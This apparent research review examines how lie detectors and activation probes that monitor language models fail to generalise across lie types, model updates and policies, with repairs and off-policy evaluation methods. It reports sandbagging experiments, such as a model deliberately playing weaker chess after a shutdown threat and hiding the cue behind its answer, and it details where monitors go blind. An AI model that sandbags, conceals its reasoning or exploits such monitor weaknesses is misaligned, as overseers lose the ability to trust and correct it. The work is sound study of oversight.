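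A cheaper version of SOLiD skipped the second review and gave every flagged response a negative reward. These false alarms penalised about half of the truthful responses, but the final policy's rate of undetected deception stayed close to that of the standard version. The researchers suggest this happened because clearly honest responses still earned higher rewards on average than ambiguous ones, but they did not test this explanation.

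### Lies that nobody requested

The models were instructed to tell most of the lies in the on-policy data. They wrote only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses at 8B, and 122 of the 2,928 at 70B, without an instruction to deceive. These spontaneous lies are the most similar to those a monitor would have to catch in use.

A fair way to compare requested and spontaneous lies is to measure how often a detector scores a lie above the truthful response to the same prompt. For requested lies, detectors did this 90% to 100% of the time. For spontaneous lies, detectors trained on other models' text did it 54% of the time at 8B and 53% at 70B, where guessing gives 50%. On-policy training raised these figures to 61% and 72%, still far below the results for requested lies. At the normal threshold, the detector caught 9% of the spontaneous lies at 8B and 2% at 70B.

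The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies are subtle. In one, an assistant tells a religious leader that explosives passed through its checks undetected, and the response labelled truthful uses nearly the same words. A probe that gives both responses the same score may be more accurate than the labels.

The lies the model was asked to tell may also be unusually easy to spot. Several of the printed examples contain stage directions, such as a nervous smile or a lowered voice, so a probe could learn to recognise theatrical writing instead of deception. Training data made by instructing the model to misbehave can therefore differ a good deal from the misbehaviour the monitor will encounter, even when the data is on-policy.

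### Training on the model's own lies did not suffice

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier lie detectors had failed because they were trained on off-policy text. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, in 12 settings designed to make models lie, in most cases without telling them to.

In the factual setting, a model answers a question neutrally and then again in a role, such as a celebrity family's publicist. Other settings produce sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In one of these, the prompt warns that a chess rating above 1200 will lead to permanent shutdown, and the model chooses a worse move than it otherwise would. In another setting, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. The star then appears beside a wrong answer, and the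 model picks that answer and justifies it without mentioning the star.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the model in it had lied. They trained each detector on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per training set, and tested it on both halves. On the lie types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning.

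Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of datasets closed the gap. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning, so it had no narrow set of labelled lies to overfit.

Whether a detector worked on a new kind of lie depended on how similar the lies looked. A detector trained on models that falsely claimed they couldn't handle ASCII (plain-text) tasks also worked on chess sandbagging, where the model again pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, even though both sets of scenarios came from MASK.

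Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If the star determined its choice but the explanation comes only from the question, the model is inventing a plausible reason, and a detector built from the same model may be unable to learn the real one. Consistent with this, models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves.
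- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may change it because the user's wording tipped the balance, without any aim to mislead. The detector then learns to recognise agreement.
- The prompt may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role, so a contradiction with its neutral answer wouldn't be a lie. The detector then learns to recognise a change of context.

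In each case, the detector can score well on familiar settings by learning what they look like.

The second and third explanations imply that some labels are wrong. The researchers first labelled responses automatically, for instance by whether the answer changed under pressure, and then had GPT-5 check the labels with full information about each case. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in a setting that tests whether a model favours its own earlier statements. They chose GPT-5 because it agreed best with a human annotator, but the comparison used only about ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%.

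Wrong labels limit a detector's measured AUROC. If a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a perfect lie detector will have a measured AUROC of 1 − ε. Random errors would have to affect a quarter of the labels to limit it to 0.75, the best result on new lie types, and they can't be that common here because the fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types. But a detector can learn systematic errors. If the labels in one setting count every change of answer as a lie, a detector trained there will score well by flagging changed answers but do badly in a setting with different errors. Part of the apparent loss could therefore come from inconsistent labels.

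This experiment shows that a detector can learn from a model's own lies and still miss most of what those lies have in common with the model's other lies. It did not compare detectors trained on on-policy and off-policy versions of the same lies, so it doesn't show that on-policy data are useless.

### Probes that transferred and probes that did not

A monitor trained on off-policy data can still perform well. The best-known example is the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which were trained partly on statements that researchers inserted as the model's responses. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on more realistic responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote itself, even though the task had also changed.

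Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that such probes were promising but not yet accurate enough for a robust defence. Their probes also sometimes responded to situations that merely involved deception.

The same approach did much worse in later tests on other lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends results on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses written by the four models being tested. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions were near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

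In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has correctly answered elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually scored the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the responses well and would have seemed successful to a developer who looked only at AUROC, but at the usual threshold it caught none of the lies.

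A detector that ranks replies well may not be detecting deception either. In this dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with identical wording, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. Detectors they had built from role-played honest and deceptive characters did no better on these replies than random directions in Llama's activations.

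Variety in the training data helped more here than it did for Hopkins and colleagues. A probe trained on all the other Liars' Bench datasets had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on Llama, with the hardest dataset excluded. The two studies used different models, detectors and labels, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

A smaller replication used the test responses of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and then tested on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset, depending on the model, but only 0.468 across datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with an AUROC between 0.157 and 0.273.

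This is consistent with the original result, because the probes had different training data and the small models were processing text written by the 70B model. The outcome also depended heavily on how the probe combined activations across tokens. In a follow-up with one of the models, averaging activations over the last four tokens instead of the whole response raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.22 to 0.58.

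*Rift* (2026) reports far better transfer. A probe trained only on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between model families and between two ways of eliciting lies, role-play and a bluffing game. But in both cases the model is prompted to deceive. The probes may be detecting that the model is following that instruction, which would also explain why FAR.AI's detectors detected requested lies so much better than spontaneous ones.

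### How a detector can end up worse than guessing

An AUROC of 0.12 or 0.157 needs a different explanation from one near 0.5, because the scores still carry information but tend to rank the two classes in reverse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows one way this can happen. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival.

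Jayabahu trained a probe to predict the true value from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. The true value and the expected answer always match in these conversations, so the training labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposite. On a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reinforcement learning to play the game, the probe's AUROC on rival conversations was 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

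The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may just have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the failures in other studies have this cause, but the problem could affect any monitor trained on data from a well-behaved policy. If honesty and obedience always coincide in that data, a probe that seems to measure honesty may instead measure obedience, and its scores may reverse when a new policy obeys an instruction to deceive.

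### Change of policy or change of task?

FAR.AI's four-way comparison kept the prompts fixed and changed the model that wrote the responses, so its false alarms are the clearest evidence of a loss from a change of policy, although scaling and labels also differed. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on the models' lies and tested them on other lies by the same models, so the fall from 0.95 to between 0.70 and 0.75 came from a change of task. The losses in the smaller replication also came from a change of task, because one model wrote all the responses.

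These losses are hard to compare directly because one study reports false alarms at a chosen recall and the other reports AUROC. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 must flag about 15% of truthful responses to catch 90% of lies, and one with an AUROC of 0.725 must flag 67%. Both kinds of change can therefore make a detector unusable at high recall.

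The remaining results mix the two changes. FAR.AI's detectors trained on MASK were tested on new questions, a new format and new writers at once. The Liars' Bench probes were trained on supplied statements and simple instructed falsehoods, then tested on the models' own words, including denials of knowledge and other lies. Their poor results show that the combined changes hurt performance, but not how much each one contributed. Al Zami and colleagues cite Kirch and colleagues, who found that probes perform worse when trained on text that the guarded model did not write. They tested probes for eight behaviours, and performance dropped most for the deception probes when the subject matter changed.

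Training data that mixes responses from different models can also make a detector look better than it is. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors that classify numerical summaries of a model's text. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test data came from several models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging responses came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote a response, and could tell two models apart even when both were honest. A developer who collects misbehaviour from one model and good behaviour from another risks the same result, because in deployment a single model produces both.

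To find out whether a monitor loses accuracy because the model changed or because the prompts changed, a developer could have the new model answer the old prompts, label a sample of its responses, and test the monitor on them. If accuracy falls on these responses, the change of model is responsible. If it falls only on new prompts, the monitor needs examples of the new task.

None of these experiments measures the most common change, from one version of a model to the next. Text by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini probably differs more from Llama 8B's own responses than the outputs of two successive Llama versions would differ from each other. The share of truthful responses flagged, over half, therefore probably overstates the loss from a routine update, unless the update also introduces a new kind of misbehaviour.

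## What happens to a monitor when the model it reads is updated?

An update can make a probe less accurate even when the text it classifies stays the same, because further training changes the activations that the probe reads. Guard models don't have this weakness because they read only text. The problem matters in practice because Google DeepMind has used the work of Kramár and colleagues to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

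### How a frozen probe loses accuracy

A network doesn't have to keep information in the same place when it is updated. If one layer multiplied its activations by a matrix R and the next layer began by undoing this, the model's outputs wouldn't change. But a probe between the two layers would compute w·Rx instead of w·x. Training adjusts the later layers to fit the earlier ones, but it doesn't adjust the probe.

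Suppose each activation has only two coordinates. Harmful prompts cluster around (1, 0) and harmless ones around (−1, 0), and both clusters are round with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe uses the first coordinate as its score. An update then rotates every activation about the origin by an angle θ. The distance between the clusters along the first coordinate shrinks from 2 to 2 cos θ, and the frozen probe's AUROC becomes Φ(√2 · cos θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

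| Rotation | AUROC of the frozen probe | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The clusters are as far apart as before, so the information survives, but the frozen probe measures along the wrong direction.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and many changes to them are at right angles to the probe's weight vector w, so they don't affect its scores. An update can also shift every score by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but makes the old threshold wrong.

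### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan tested how often ordinary updates cause this problem in two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar. For each monitor, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers and then froze them.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory to run. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Three of these updates trained separate adapters for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information. Three more merged these adapters permanently into the original weights. The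 last, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on a quantised model.

Three kinds of quantised model were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells, each one a probe tested after one update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
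| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapters made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning rather than from how the software runs the adapter. QLoRA did the most damage, but it used only the refusal adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters, so some of the difference may come from the training data.

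Changes in the model's behaviour can't explain these losses, because the test prompts stayed the same and the probes read each prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. The figures therefore exclude any further loss from judging text written by the updated model. In a smaller check on 12 cells, probes that read responses lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for those that read prompts.

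The monitors differed widely in how well they survived.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Fell by at least 0.05 | Median loss of recall at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 6.7 points | 13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 10.0 points | 8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 11.7 points | 6.9 points |
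| Unsafe versus safe-sounding requests | 0.993 | 7.9% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |

Recall can fall sharply even when AUROC barely changes. The median high-stakes probe lost 0.014 of AUROC but 11.7 points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The recall figures at that rate are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, which allowed only one false alarm.

A third of the cells in this table involve quantisation, which did little harm, so the rates understate the effect of fine-tuning. At most 16 of the 360 large drops among the personal-information probes can have come from quantisation, so at least 82% of those probes had a large drop after fine-tuning.

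Duan suggests that a narrow feature such as the presence of a phone number may depend on directions in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily displaces it. Some of the fine-tuning also directly changed how the models handle personal information. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always ruin the matching probe, since the probe for unsafe requests stayed comparatively stable after refusal training.

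### Larger updates that did less damage

Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that heavier training does not necessarily harm a monitor more than a small update such as a LoRA adapter. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which had not yet been tuned for chat, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples from its larger model R1.

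When the model was updated, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, also found that probes trained on base models often work on the chat versions.

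In the two-dimensional example, a 30° rotation lowers AUROC by only 0.03, so rotations of this size need not do much harm. On the DeepSeek models, a calculation based on rotation alone predicts that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation a new probe achieves, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to w.

These results conflict less with Duan's than they seem to. Tsatsos used the same prompts as Duan's most stable monitor and chose the layer that worked best on the training data, while Duan's figures include all six layers. A personal-information probe might not have worked as well after the update.

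The probes also raised more false alarms at their default threshold, which the stable AUROC did not show. They flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts when reading the base models, and 38% to 68% when reading the DeepSeek models.

Reinforcement learning can leave a model's activations almost unchanged or alter them substantially. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained this way differed little from their base models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Its probe, which is not a safety monitor, identifies which task a prompt has assigned to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of a probe retrained at each stage fell to 79.2%.

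Retraining recovered only about half of the loss. But when Duan retrained probes in 42 cells, the median recovery was 98%, so almost all of the information had survived there. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison can't distinguish a rotation from a real loss of information.

The probe's design matters too. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early versions of a model to predict whether the model would answer correctly. One design still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

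### Realigning the activations

Retraining a probe requires labelled examples, but Duan also tested a repair that doesn't. It assumes that the developer can still run the old model:

1. Collect unlabelled prompts that are not in the test set.
2. Run each prompt through both models and record the old activation x and the new activation x′ at the probe's layer.
3. Fit a map A that turns each x′ into something close to the matching x.
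4. In use, apply A to every new activation and give the result to the old probe, so that the score becomes w·(Ax′).

In the two-dimensional example, the map A would rotate the activations back by θ. The labels are unnecessary because A only has to translate between the two models, and the old probe was already trained on them. One map can serve every probe at the same layer.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells across three updates. In 105 cells, the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in the other 111. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC. At best, realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan mismatched the pairs of activations or used a random rotation as the map, the probes became much worse. The improvement therefore depends on matching each prompt's old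 and new activations.

A repair counted as successful if the probe recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. This standard was lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would meet it by returning to 0.71. The personal-information results are much better than this minimum, but AUROC measures ranking, so they don't show whether the old threshold still works.

Realignment can't restore information that the new model no longer represents, however good the map is. It also keeps the old probe's mistakes, so if that probe never learned to recognise some kind of misbehaviour, even a perfect translation of the activations won't help. And a map fitted to ordinary prompts may be inaccurate on the rare inputs that a safety monitor is meant to catch.

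The same idea can work between models that have no common ancestor. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used about a thousand unlabelled conversations to learn maps for 42 pairings of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each map combines several layers of one model to reconstruct a layer of the other. With these maps, a probe that detects hallucinations in one model could also be used on another, and it transferred better than with any earlier mapping method they tried.

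### Describing activations by their relation to anchors

A developer can also avoid fitting a map by training the probe on features that change less between models. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) proposed describing each example by its similarity to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026) applied this method to probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

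They choose, for example, 300 anchor prompts and record each model's activation aᵢ for every one. A new input with activation x then becomes a list of 300 angles,

arccos( x·aᵢ / (|x| · |aᵢ|) ).

The seventeenth number is always the angle to the seventeenth anchor, regardless of the model or how many coordinates its activations have. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change the angles. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so that they don't have to match layers between models. A new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

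A probe that uses these angles was about as accurate as an ordinary probe on the model it was trained on. To test transfer, the researchers treated each model in a pool as the target in turn and applied a probe trained on one of the others, choosing the probe that worked best across the rest of the pool. In each kind of task, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) that a probe trained on the target achieved. By contrast, ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance on trivia questions, even though the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions.

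The table shows the AUROC on models in the pool and on three models outside it. OLMo and Gemma were already in the pool for the mathematics task.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target | Transferred within the pool | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe responses (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
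| Correct mathematics solutions | 0.818 | 0.780 | – | – | 0.524 |

The BeaverTails results for the outside models are unreliable because those models rarely gave unsafe responses. GPT-OSS did so 1.5% of the time, or in about three cases in a test set of 200. But transfer to Gemma and GPT-OSS was also weak on Toxic-chat, where unsafe responses were more common.

Transfer failed more clearly in mathematics, where the transferred probe was close to guessing. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached 0.787, so the model's activations contained the information. Every probe transferred to Llama 3.2 3B was also near chance at identifying the correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although a probe trained on that model worked well.

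Losses from transfer were also larger at low false-positive rates. In mathematics, transfer within the pool lowered AUROC by only 0.038, but the share of correct solutions recognised at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 49.1% to 38.7%.

Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and normal answers, then tested frozen probes for unsafe requests. AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.098 on average for ordinary probes, and by 0.001 to 0.042 for the anchored probes that combined several layers.

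Rotation can't fully explain this advantage. Rotation leaves the angles unchanged only if the updated model recomputes the anchors' activations, but these tests reused the old activations. Recomputing them did not reliably help the combined probes and sometimes made them worse. Anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model in every fine-tuning condition. Combining layers may account for much of the benefit, but the experiment did not include an ordinary probe that read all the layers.

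### Replacing the whole model

Neither Duan nor Bakker and Louizos followed a monitor from a deployed frontier model to its next full generation. Duan's updates kept the same architecture and almost all the original weights. Bakker and Louizos included Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models in their pool, but these had 3 to 7 billion parameters and the tests used short tasks. Neither study measured long agent sessions or trained a model to evade its probe.

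In Bakker and Louizos's tests on unsafe responses and mathematics, each model also wrote its own answers, so the text changed along with the activations. It isn't clear how much of the loss came from each change.

A frozen probe may perform worse after an update because the model's activations have changed or because the model writes different text. A developer could separate these causes by running old, labelled transcripts through the new model and testing the probe on the resulting activations. Since the text is the same, any drop in performance would come from the activations. This test needs no new labels for a monitor of harmful commands, since a command that deletes a database is harmful whichever model processes it. The old labels may not be valid for a lie detector, because the new model may believe a statement that the old model knew was false.

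## Can old data show how a monitor will do on a new policy?

Before deploying a new agent, a developer often has labelled logs only from the old one. Off-policy evaluation uses one policy's data to estimate how another policy would perform. Reinforcement learning researchers developed it to predict a new policy's total reward without running it, since testing it on a patient or a robot could be dangerous. The same formulas estimate a monitor's error rate if the developer counts the monitor's mistakes instead of rewards.

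### Reweighting the old logs

In the three-action example, the old agent changed access permissions (action C) once in 1,000 actions, and the new one does so 30% of the time. The monitor is always wrong about C, so its true error rate on the new agent is 30.7%. Suppose the developer has n = 10,000 labelled actions from the old agent, with eᵢ = 1 where the monitor was wrong and 0 where it was right. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each mistake by the importance weight wᵢ of its action and takes the average:

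Ê = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · eᵢ.

This gives exactly the right answer on average over many possible logs if three conditions hold. The old policy must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take, the developer must know how likely each policy is to take each action, and the monitor's error on an action must not depend on which policy took it.

Any single log can still give a poor estimate. About 10 of the 10,000 actions are Cs, each with a weight of 300, and they contribute 30 of the 30.7 percentage points. A log with 7 Cs gives an estimate of 22%, and one with 13 gives 40%. The count falls outside the range of 7 to 13 about a quarter of the time.

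Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Ê = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The self-normalised estimate is 24% with 7 Cs and 36% with 13. Unlike the ordinary importance sampling estimate, it can't exceed 100%. In a log of 1,000 actions with four Cs, the ordinary estimate is 121% and the self-normalised one is 64%. The self-normalised estimate is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

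### How much the old logs are worth

An average of n independent values, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. A weighted average has variance σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted values that would give the same variance:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For a large log, the effective sample size is about n divided by the mean of the squared weights. In the example, that mean is 90.7, so 10,000 old actions are equivalent to about 110 actions from the new policy.

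Even 110 is too high, because the formula assumes that errors vary equally for all actions, while here the mistakes are concentrated in the most heavily weighted action. Computing the variances directly shows that ordinary importance sampling on all 10,000 old actions is only as informative as 24 labelled actions from the new agent, and the self-normalised estimate is as informative as 49.

An effective sample size computed from a log can also be badly wrong. If a log of 1,000 old actions happens to contain no C, the formula gives about 720, but the true figure is 11. The weights in that log average only 0.70 instead of about 1, which is a warning sign.

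Confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the averaged values lie in a known range. Here the range is 0 to 300, so the 95% interval for 10,000 actions is the estimate plus or minus 407 percentage points. Jiang and Li note that researchers usually assume a normal distribution instead, because strict intervals are too pessimistic. In this example, the normal assumption gives an interval of 12% to 49%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises treating a wide interval as a sign that the data do not support a confident claim.

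### Estimating recall and false alarms

The same weights give separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. Let yᵢ = 1 if action i is harmful and fᵢ = 1 if the monitor flags it. Then

recall = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ · fᵢ / Σ wᵢ · yᵢ

false-positive rate = Σ wᵢ · (1 − yᵢ) · fᵢ / Σ wᵢ · (1 − yᵢ).

Suppose the 10,000 old actions include 50 harmful edits and 10 harmful access changes. The monitor flagged 49 of the edits and none of the access changes, so its recall on the old agent is 49 out of 60, or 82%. Each edit has a weight of 2.02 and each access change a weight of 300, so the estimated recall on the new agent is 99 / 3,101, or 3%. If the monitor also flagged 99 of the 9,940 harmless actions, its false-positive rate is about 1% with or without the weights.

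The recall estimate uses only the 60 harmful actions, which have an effective sample size of about 11. A developer with 10,000 labels may therefore have very little evidence about recall, which matters most for safety.

### Long sessions

An agent's earlier actions affect which situations it meets later, so weighting each action separately isn't enough. Let ρ_t = q(a_t|s_t) / p(a_t|s_t) be the weight of the action at step t, and let ρ_{1:t} be the product of the weights up to that step. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever agent takes it, so its probabilities cancel out. If m_t = 1 when the monitor makes a mistake at step t, ordinary importance sampling estimates the number of mistakes in a session of T steps by averaging this quantity over the logged sessions:

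ρ_{1:T} · (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_T).

The per-decision form uses the fact that later actions can't change an earlier mistake:

ρ_{1:1} · m_1 + ρ_{1:2} · m_2 + … + ρ_{1:T} · m_T.

Leaving out the later weights usually reduces the noise and adds no bias. Dividing each product by its average across sessions gives a self-normalised version, which Jiang and Li describe as the most practical estimator in this family.

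But the products still grow quickly. Suppose the old agent chose equally between two options at every step, and the new one chooses one of them about 72% of the time. The mean squared weight is then about 1.2 per step. After 50 steps it is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, so 10,000 logged sessions give about as much information as one session from the new agent. After 10 steps it is 6.2, and the same logs give as much information as about 1,600 sessions. The per-decision form can therefore measure the monitor's mistakes early in a session but not late in one, when the new agent may have moved furthest from the old logs.

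Developers may not know the old policy's probabilities either. If the old policy was a language model, they can record its probabilities, or recompute them if they still have the model. They can't do this for logs written by people, and estimating the probabilities from the log adds error. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) attributes its more accurate importance-sampling results to using the true probabilities.

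### Predicting mistakes instead of reweighting them

Fitted Q evaluation needs no importance weights. It trains a critic Q(s, a) to predict how many mistakes the monitor will make from an action to the end of the session. Training starts with Q₀ = 0. In each round, it computes a target for every logged step,

y = m + Σ q(a′|s′) · Q_k(s′, a′), with the sum taken over all next actions a′,

and fits the next critic, Q_{k+1}, to these targets. At the end of a session, the second term is zero. Averaging the final critic's predictions over starting situations and the new agent's first actions gives the estimate.

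This method averages over the new agent's next actions instead of taking the maximum, as Q-learning does, so it doesn't pick out the actions the critic misjudges most. But the average still includes actions missing from the log. The method works if the critic can represent the true values and the log covers what the new agent does. Otherwise it can be biased, and Jiang and Li explain that such bias is generally hard to measure from the data. For example, if C is missing from the critic's training data and the critic predicts a 1% monitor error rate for it, as for other actions, the method will estimate an error rate of 1% instead of 30.7%.

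The doubly robust estimator combines prediction with weighting. For a single step, let ê(a) be the predicted error rate on action a. The estimator is

Ê = Σ q(a) · ê(a) + (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · (eᵢ − ê(aᵢ)).

The first sum is the prediction for the new agent, and the second corrects it using the prediction's errors on the old logs. Suppose ê is 80% for C and 1% for the other actions. The first sum is then 24.7%. The corrected estimate is 29% with 7 Cs in the log and 33% with 13. This range is much narrower than the 22% to 40% from ordinary importance sampling. If ê is 1% for C as well, the corrected estimate also ranges from 22% to 40%.

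Jiang and Li extended this to sessions by working backwards from the last step:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · ( m_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ).

Here Q̂ is the critic, V̂(s_t) is its average over the new agent's actions, and D_{t+1} is zero after the last step. The estimate is the average of D_1 over the logged sessions. It is unbiased if the weights are correct and the developer fits the critic on separate data. According to *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), "doubly robust" means that the estimates are good if either the model is accurate or the data policy is known. Neither condition guarantees a precise estimate. Even with a perfect critic, randomness in the environment adds noise, which the weights can amplify. If C never appears in the log, the estimate for C depends entirely on the prediction.

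### Which estimators hold up in benchmarks

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments and found none that was clearly best. They counted how often each method came within 10% of the best result. The top method, which combines fitted Q evaluation with a doubly robust estimator, did so 30.0% of the time, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q evaluation alone and 4.7% for self-normalised per-decision importance sampling. Long sessions and large differences between policies hurt every method. Fitted Q evaluation did best when data were scarce, but the combined methods did much better when the critic lacked important information about the situation.

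*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) found that coverage had a large effect on how well the estimates ranked policies. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings (1 for the correct order, 0 for no relation) was 0.69 on tasks where the logs covered the new policies well and 0.25 on tasks where the policies differed more from the data. The tasks also differed in other ways, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. No method was reliable on all datasets. When one version of fitted Q evaluation failed, it severely overestimated the value of poor policies, which is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

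A newer benchmark gives similar results. In *STITCH-OPE*, Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025) tested seven estimators on five simulated control tasks, each with ten policies to rank. The table shows each estimator's average and lowest rank correlation across the five tasks.

| Estimator | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| STITCH-OPE | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Step-by-step simulation | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
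| Doubly robust | 0.41 | −0.48 |
| Whole-session simulation | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Importance sampling | 0.19 | −0.60 |
| Estimated visit frequencies | 0.15 | −0.40 |

The simulation methods learn from the logs how the environment behaves, then simulate the new policy acting in it. STITCH-OPE, the researchers' own method, generates short pieces of a session and joins them, so errors have less time to build up. The last method replaces the product of weights with an estimate of how much more or less often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy than in the logs.

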